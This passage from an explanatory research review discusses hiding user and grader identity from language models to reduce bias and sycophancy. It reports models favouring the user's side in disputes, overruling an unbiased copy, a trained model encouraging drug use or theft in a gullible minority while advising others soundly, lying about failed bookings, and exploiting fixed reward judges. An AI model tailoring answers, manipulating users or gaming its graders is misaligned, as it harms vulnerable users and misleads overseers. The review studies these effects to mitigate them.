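| "Answer as if you didn't know" | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every attempt to make the models ignore the information moved their answers further from those they gave when they had never seen it. Asking the models to imagine not knowing it moved them furthest. The answers also moved further away in the last condition, where the conversation contained the full scenario and then a redacted one, and the model was told to consider only the second.

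These distances reflect a shift in the answers for everyone, not greater prejudice. The instruction to ignore race and gender, for example, made both models more inclined to say yes. The first three instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups, although both models still favoured Black people. With the redacted copy, the remaining differences were no longer significant. A shift in log-odds need not change the decision, because a model that is almost certain of "yes" can become a little more or less certain and still approve the loan.

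The second test was for sycophancy toward the asker. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about washing up, with a full account from each side. The user labelled one account "my side" and the other "their side", then asked the model to choose. Swapping the labels changed nothing else of substance, so a fair model would pick the same account either way.

Qwen and GPT-4.1 both strongly favoured whichever side the user claimed. Swapping the user's side moved the log-odds by an average of 16.1 in Qwen and 9.3 in GPT-4.1. Qwen's bias stayed above 11 when it was given instructions. Most instructions reduced GPT-4.1's bias to between 2.5 and 6.6, but telling it not to be sycophantic made it side against the user, with a shift of 5.9 in the other direction.

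### Consulting a copy that never saw the identity

Unlike a person, who can't forget a fact on request, a language model can put the question to a fresh copy of itself that never received the fact. Christian and Mazor gave Qwen and GPT-4.1 a tool for doing this. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used it in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. GPT-4.1 never mentioned race or gender explicitly in these calls, but a third of them still contained gendered pronouns, as did 78% of Qwen's. In the disputes, the models rarely used the tool and often gave the copy too little information.

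Christian and Mazor therefore wrote properly redacted calls themselves and tested what the models did with the copy's reply. In the loan and promotion decisions, both models mostly adopted it. Their answers were closer to the blind answers than with any instruction alone, and no significant difference between groups remained.

In the disputes, the copy read about "Person D" and "Person Q" and couldn't tell which was the user. Sycophancy was much weaker than with instructions alone but didn't disappear, because the models overruled the copy more often when it sided against the user. GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of verdicts in the user's favour and 76% of those against. Qwen accepted 94% and 89%, but Christian and Mazor also give its overall rate as 85%, which can't be right if both of the other figures are higher.

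They call this remaining bias intentional because the model had access to an unbiased answer. The evidence doesn't establish intent, since a model that simply averaged the copy's answer with its own biased one would produce the same pattern. Either way, the copy's answer should go straight to the user, without passing through a model that knows who is asking.

### Blinded copies and correction inside the model

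Christian and Mazor built their loan and promotion scenarios from templates, so deleting race, gender and pronouns removed every cue to race and gender from the text the blinded copy of the model received. Anonymizing a real user's message would still leave its dialect, topics and experiences, and the blinded copy could respond to those cues just as the original model does.

Bias can be corrected inside the model without finding the cue in the text. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added one line to anonymized résumés, listing membership in an alumni network at either a historically Black university or a mostly white one. The models treated the two groups of candidates differently. Removing race-related directions from the activations significantly reduced the gap, even though those directions had been found in a separate, synthetic dataset.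 A university also signals prestige and region, but this reduction suggests that race explained part of the gap.

This approach requires access to the model's activations, and it works unevenly, as it did in Yan and colleagues' film experiment. Self-blinding works with any model that accepts a prompt, but it roughly doubles the number of calls.

Another advantage of the two approaches over the anonymizers is that researchers tested how they affect a model's answers. The masking, paraphrasing and content-editing experiments measured whether a model could still guess the writer's attributes or name. Christian and Mazor measured decisions and, in the disputes, agreement with the user. The work on activations measured hiring decisions and film recommendations. A model that guesses less accurately doesn't necessarily answer more consistently, as OLMo's response to dialect showed in Tonneau and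 colleagues' experiment.

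## Whether a model in training could still guess its grader

Rewriting a user's text and consulting a blinded copy both change what a finished model receives. Developers could also hide information earlier, during reinforcement learning, by not telling the model who grades its answers or what that person believes. If conservative graders prefer one answer and liberal graders another, a model that can't tell which kind of grader it has can't reliably pick its grader's preferred answer. Tailoring answers to the grader should then earn less reward, so the model should learn to do it less.

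### Where the idea comes from

Nobody appears to have published this as a standalone training method. The closest statement is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare ratings by paid annotators with the thumbs-up that users give. They consider annotators harder to exploit because the model usually "does not have any information about the annotator", so it can learn only the tricks that work on average across all annotators. The main exception they name is when annotators chat with the model themselves, because their messages reveal something about them.

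Williams and colleagues describe how annotation usually works, not a safeguard they recommend. Earlier writers worried about models that understand their graders but proposed other remedies. In the talk *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, Ajeya Cotra imagines a model that knows OpenAI is training it. The model reasons that the company has probably hired online gig workers to compare its answers, and that they will favour whatever fits their idea of how an AI should act. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) warns that a supervisor's mistakes can reward a model for exploiting the supervisor's weaknesses. His remedies include splitting tasks into pieces that are easier to check, having AI systems argue for opposing answers, and examining the model's internal state. These would make the grader harder to fool, but the model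 could identify it just as easily.

Even if developers hide the grader's name and opinions, the model can still pick up information about the grader from cues in the prompt, the task format and the rewards.

### Cues in the prompt

Williams and colleagues tested how training affects a model when its prompts contain cues about who is grading it. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from users simulated by language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement to give in. Background text in the prompt described the minority as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

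Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to advise everyone else properly. This still happened when the text no longer called these users gullible, so a model can identify such a group from other consistent differences. In another setting, the model inferred users' political opinions from their questions. It was already sycophantic before training, and afterwards it agreed with even the most extreme views.

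Other safeguards worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data helped little, even when they made up 75% of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a travel-booking task, for example, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking. The model that targeted the 2% also scored about the same on standard sycophancy tests as it had before its training, so a developer couldn't use those tests to check whether blinding had worked.

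The simulated users probably differed more sharply than real ones do, and in the main experiment the text made the relevant trait almost explicit. The experiment therefore shows what training can do with a clear cue, but not whether a faint one would be enough. It also illustrates why blinding might help, since sound advice would satisfy 98% of users if the model had to treat everyone alike.

Faint cues are at least detectable in a model's activations when it answers. *The Dialect Tax* trained probes on the activations from which nine small open models produced their answers to reasoning problems. The probes identified whether a problem was in African American or standard English with at least 99% accuracy, and with at least 86% accuracy even when the models received the text one character at a time.

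These cues describe the person who wrote the prompt, who is often not the grader.

| How the answer earns its reward | Whom the prompt's style describes |
|---|---|
| A user rates a reply in their own chat | The grader |
| An annotator chats with the model and picks the better reply | The grader |
| An annotator compares replies to someone else's prompt | Someone other than the grader |
| A reward model or a language-model judge scores the reply | The asker, while the grader is a program |
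| A program checks the reply against a known solution | The asker, whose opinions don't affect the score |

A model could lose reward by tailoring its answer to the person who wrote the prompt if the annotator rating it is someone else who wants a different answer.

The asker's identity can still affect the reward if the grader favours answers that suit the asker. An annotator might do so deliberately, if told to judge how useful a reply is to the person who asked. A reward model might do so because of its training data. In the Anthropic ratings that *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* analysed, the raters had held the conversations themselves, so a reply that matched the user's beliefs also matched the rater's. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to reward agreement with whoever wrote the prompt, even when that person is not the grader.

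Developers could therefore hide cues about the asker from the grader as well as the model. A reward model has less basis for rewarding answers that match the asker's politics if the prompt it receives doesn't reveal them.

### The format of the task

The layout of a training task can also suggest who will grade it. A programming problem with tests attached suggests that a program will check the answer, while a request for advice about a family quarrel suggests a person or a reward model. Models may also know from their pretraining text how companies recruit and instruct raters. In the questionnaire experiments, a multiple-choice format was enough for models to describe the asker as a researcher or pollster when the prompt contained no information about who was asking.

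Knowledge about graders in general could help a model guess what most of them like before it has learned this from rewards. It doesn't help the model tailor answers to individuals, because the model can't use it to tell a liberal annotator from a conservative colleague rating the same batch of answers.

Models may still notice such signs even when developers try to discourage it. According to *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic removed parts of its training that had accidentally encouraged models to reason about being tested. Opus 4.5, released in 2025, still mentioned being tested about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5, though less often than Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the change, because a more capable model may notice more. A model that recognizes a test also may not know who grades it.

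Atla, a company that builds models to evaluate other models, designed an experiment to test whether a model can identify its grader and adapt to it. The model has several parallel conversations with a judge, which is another language model. The experimenters tell the model the judge's real name in one conversation, a wrong name in another, and nothing in a third. The model also guesses the judge's identity. With *N* possible judges, guessing correctly more than 1/*N* of the time would show that the model can infer something about the judge from their exchanges. Scoring higher when given the right name than the wrong one would show that it adapts to the judge.

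Atla's post describes the design but gives no results. The most relevant comparison for blinding is between giving the model the judge's right name and giving it no name, because the difference is the reward the model loses when developers hide the judge. A small difference could mean either that the model can't exploit the judge or that it identified the judge without being told, so the experiment needs both measures.

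### What a guess about the grader is worth

Some invented numbers show how much a model could gain by guessing. Suppose there are two types of grader, and each rewards only the answer it prefers. The model guesses the type correctly with probability *a*, whichever type it is. If it follows its guess, it gives graders the answer they prefer a share *a* of the time. If it ignores the guess and always serves the larger group, which makes up a share *m* of graders, it succeeds a share *m* of the time. The guess therefore adds

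max(0, *a* − *m*).

The table shows the gain in percentage points.

| Larger group's share | Guess right 65% of the time | Guess right 80% of the time | Guess right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 30 | 49 |
| 75% | 0 | 5 | 24 |
| 98% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If two types of grader are equally common, a guess that is right 65% of the time raises the model's success rate from 50% to 65%. If the split is 75/25, the same guess doesn't help. When it points to the smaller group, the grader belongs to that group only 38% of the time, so the model does better to always serve the majority, which succeeds 75% of the time. If the guess is right 80% of the time, a grader it places in the smaller group belongs there 57% of the time, and the model does better to follow the guess.

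GPT-4o guessed a person's party from a single text with about 65% accuracy, but some texts reveal much more than others. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time about a fifth of graders and 57.5% of the time about the rest, which averages 65%. If graders split 75/25, the model can follow its guess for the revealing fifth and give the rest the answer the majority prefers. It then succeeds 79% of the time, 4 points more than if it always gave the majority's answer, although its average accuracy suggested no gain.

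A model can also learn to use a cue that improves its average score only slightly. In the therapy experiment, identifying every exploitable user could raise the share of satisfied users by at most 2 percentage points, from 98% to 100%. The model still learned to identify them, probably because encouragement scored much higher than sound advice in the few conversations that contained the cue.

Graders may also accept an even-handed answer. Suppose that matching the grader's view earns a reward of 1, contradicting it earns 0, and an even-handed answer earns *u* from every grader. If there are two equally common types of grader, a fully blinded model earns 0.5 on average by taking a side, so the even-handed answer is better when *u* is above 0.5. A model that guesses the type correctly 80% of the time earns 0.8 on average by tailoring its answer, so the even-handed answer is better only when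 *u* is above 0.8. Blinding therefore changes the best strategy when *u* is between 0.5 and 0.8.

If graders split 75/25, even a model that can't tell them apart earns 0.75 on average by always siding with the majority. If the even-handed answer earns only 0.7, a blinded model learns to give every grader the majority's answer instead.

### What the rewards teach without any cue

A model can learn the majority's taste without any information about individual graders, because the rewards convey it. Suppose grader *i* scores an answer as

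*q* + *s* + *d*ᵢ,

where *q* is the answer's quality, *s* is a bias that all graders share, and *d*ᵢ is that grader's personal deviation. Averaged over many graders, the personal deviations cancel and leave *q* + *s*. Blinding makes it harder for the model to exploit *d*ᵢ but does nothing about *s*.

Raters may share a bias because of their working conditions, even if they don't share opinions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that working for long periods under distressing conditions may change raters' preferences in similar ways, in which case averaging their ratings wouldn't necessarily remove the change. They also propose a framework for auditing this effect.

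*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) gives better-established examples of what models learn from flawed rewards, such as sycophancy, overlong answers, and answers that are more convincing without being more accurate. A model can write at length or sound confident without knowing anything about its grader, so blinding doesn't remove this problem. The paper looks for such biases in the reward model's preferences before anyone trains a language model on them.

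A fixed grader may be especially easy to learn from. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post on Google DeepMind's alignment blog, reports that a model trained directly on a language-model judge's scores learned to exploit the judge in every setup the researchers tried. They suspect that a model trained strongly against any fixed source of reward will find flaws in it unless something counteracts this, and report that debate between models can do so on the tasks they studied. Hiding the judge's name wouldn't solve the problem, because the model could still learn from the scores which answers the judge overrates.

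### Whose taste a reward model has

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested whether reward models favour some groups' opinions over others. Seven open reward models scored every possible answer to questions from US opinion surveys. Elle converted the scores for each question into a distribution over the answers,

P(answer) = exp(score) / Σ exp(score),

where the sum runs over all the answers to that question, and compared it with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

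How closely a model matched people in general depended mainly on the model, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across models. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67 overall, 0.91 when comparing only income groups and 0.83 for party, but 0.05 for citizenship. People with incomes below $30,000 and those who gave their party as "Other" were among the groups the models matched best, while the models matched people with more extreme political views less closely. Prompting the reward models to take a particular group's perspective didn't overcome these biases.

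The consistent order could partly come from the formula. If two answers' scores differ by 0.1, the formula gives them probabilities of about 52% and 48%; if they differ by 3, about 95% and 5%. A reward model whose scores are close together will look like a population that is split on every question, and will seem closest to groups whose members disagree. People with extreme political views probably disagree less among themselves, so they would seem far from such a model whichever opinions it scores higher. The scale of the scores varies a great deal between reward models, as *The Dialect Tax* notes in another context.

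The study also can't show that these preferences came from human raters. Developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, which have already picked up opinions from their training text. A model in training learns whatever the reward model scores highly, regardless of where the preferences came from.

Dialect provides a more direct test of whether rewards favour answers that match the asker. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) gave reward models prompts in African American English and in mainstream English, each with one answer in either dialect. The models generally scored the mainstream answer higher, whichever dialect the prompt used. A language model trained on these rewards could therefore learn to answer everyone in mainstream English without guessing who is asking. Many users may want this, since a chatbot that imitates their dialect can seem mocking.

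*The Dialect Tax* held the answer constant and changed the dialect of the problem. Eight of ten reward models gave significantly different scores to the two versions. On average, answers to algorithm problems scored higher when the problem was in standard English, while answers to logic and planning problems scored higher when it was in African American English. The differences were small and may not affect training much. Many methods compare several answers to the same prompt, so a bonus that depends only on the prompt's dialect raises all their scores equally and doesn't change their ranking. The bonus could matter more when developers train on separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from different conversations.

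Choosing different graders, or instructing them differently, can change a bias that graders share, which blinding can't do. The raters in Community Alignment didn't share Chatbot Arena voters' preference for validating invalid moral and interpersonal claims. Raters like them would reward a model less for flattering users in such cases, even if the model could identify the raters exactly.

### What partial blinding would gain and lose

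No study appears to have trained otherwise identical models with and without information about their human graders, then compared how much the models tailor their answers. The argument for blinding therefore rests on reasoning about rewards and on experiments like the one with simulated therapy users.

Blinding can help even when it is imperfect. In the simple case where every guess is equally reliable, with a 75/25 split, reducing the accuracy of the model's guesses from 80% to 70% removes the entire benefit of following them. Paraphrasing a prompt leaves many cues to its writer, but it may remove enough of them that tailoring answers no longer helps the model.

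When the grader and the asker are different people, hiding the grader's name and opinions from the model barely harms its answers, because a helpful answer doesn't depend on them. It may also achieve little, since models usually know nothing about individual annotators, as Williams and colleagues point out. Blinding can help more when users grade their own conversations, but it may also remove cues that a good answer needs. In the therapy experiment, the model could target users because it knew they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which a careful counsellor would also want to know in order to protect them.

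Blinding keeps training from rewarding a model for using such cues, but it doesn't teach the model to ignore them. The model will still encounter them after release, and associations from pretraining could still influence its answers. A developer could instead leave labels such as "conservative grader" in the prompt but assign them at random. The labels would then be unrelated to the reward, and a model that tailored its answers to them would often contradict the actual grader. This could teach the model to disregard explicit labels, provided that some other answer earns more reward on average, but not necessarily to disregard dialect, topic or other indirect cues.
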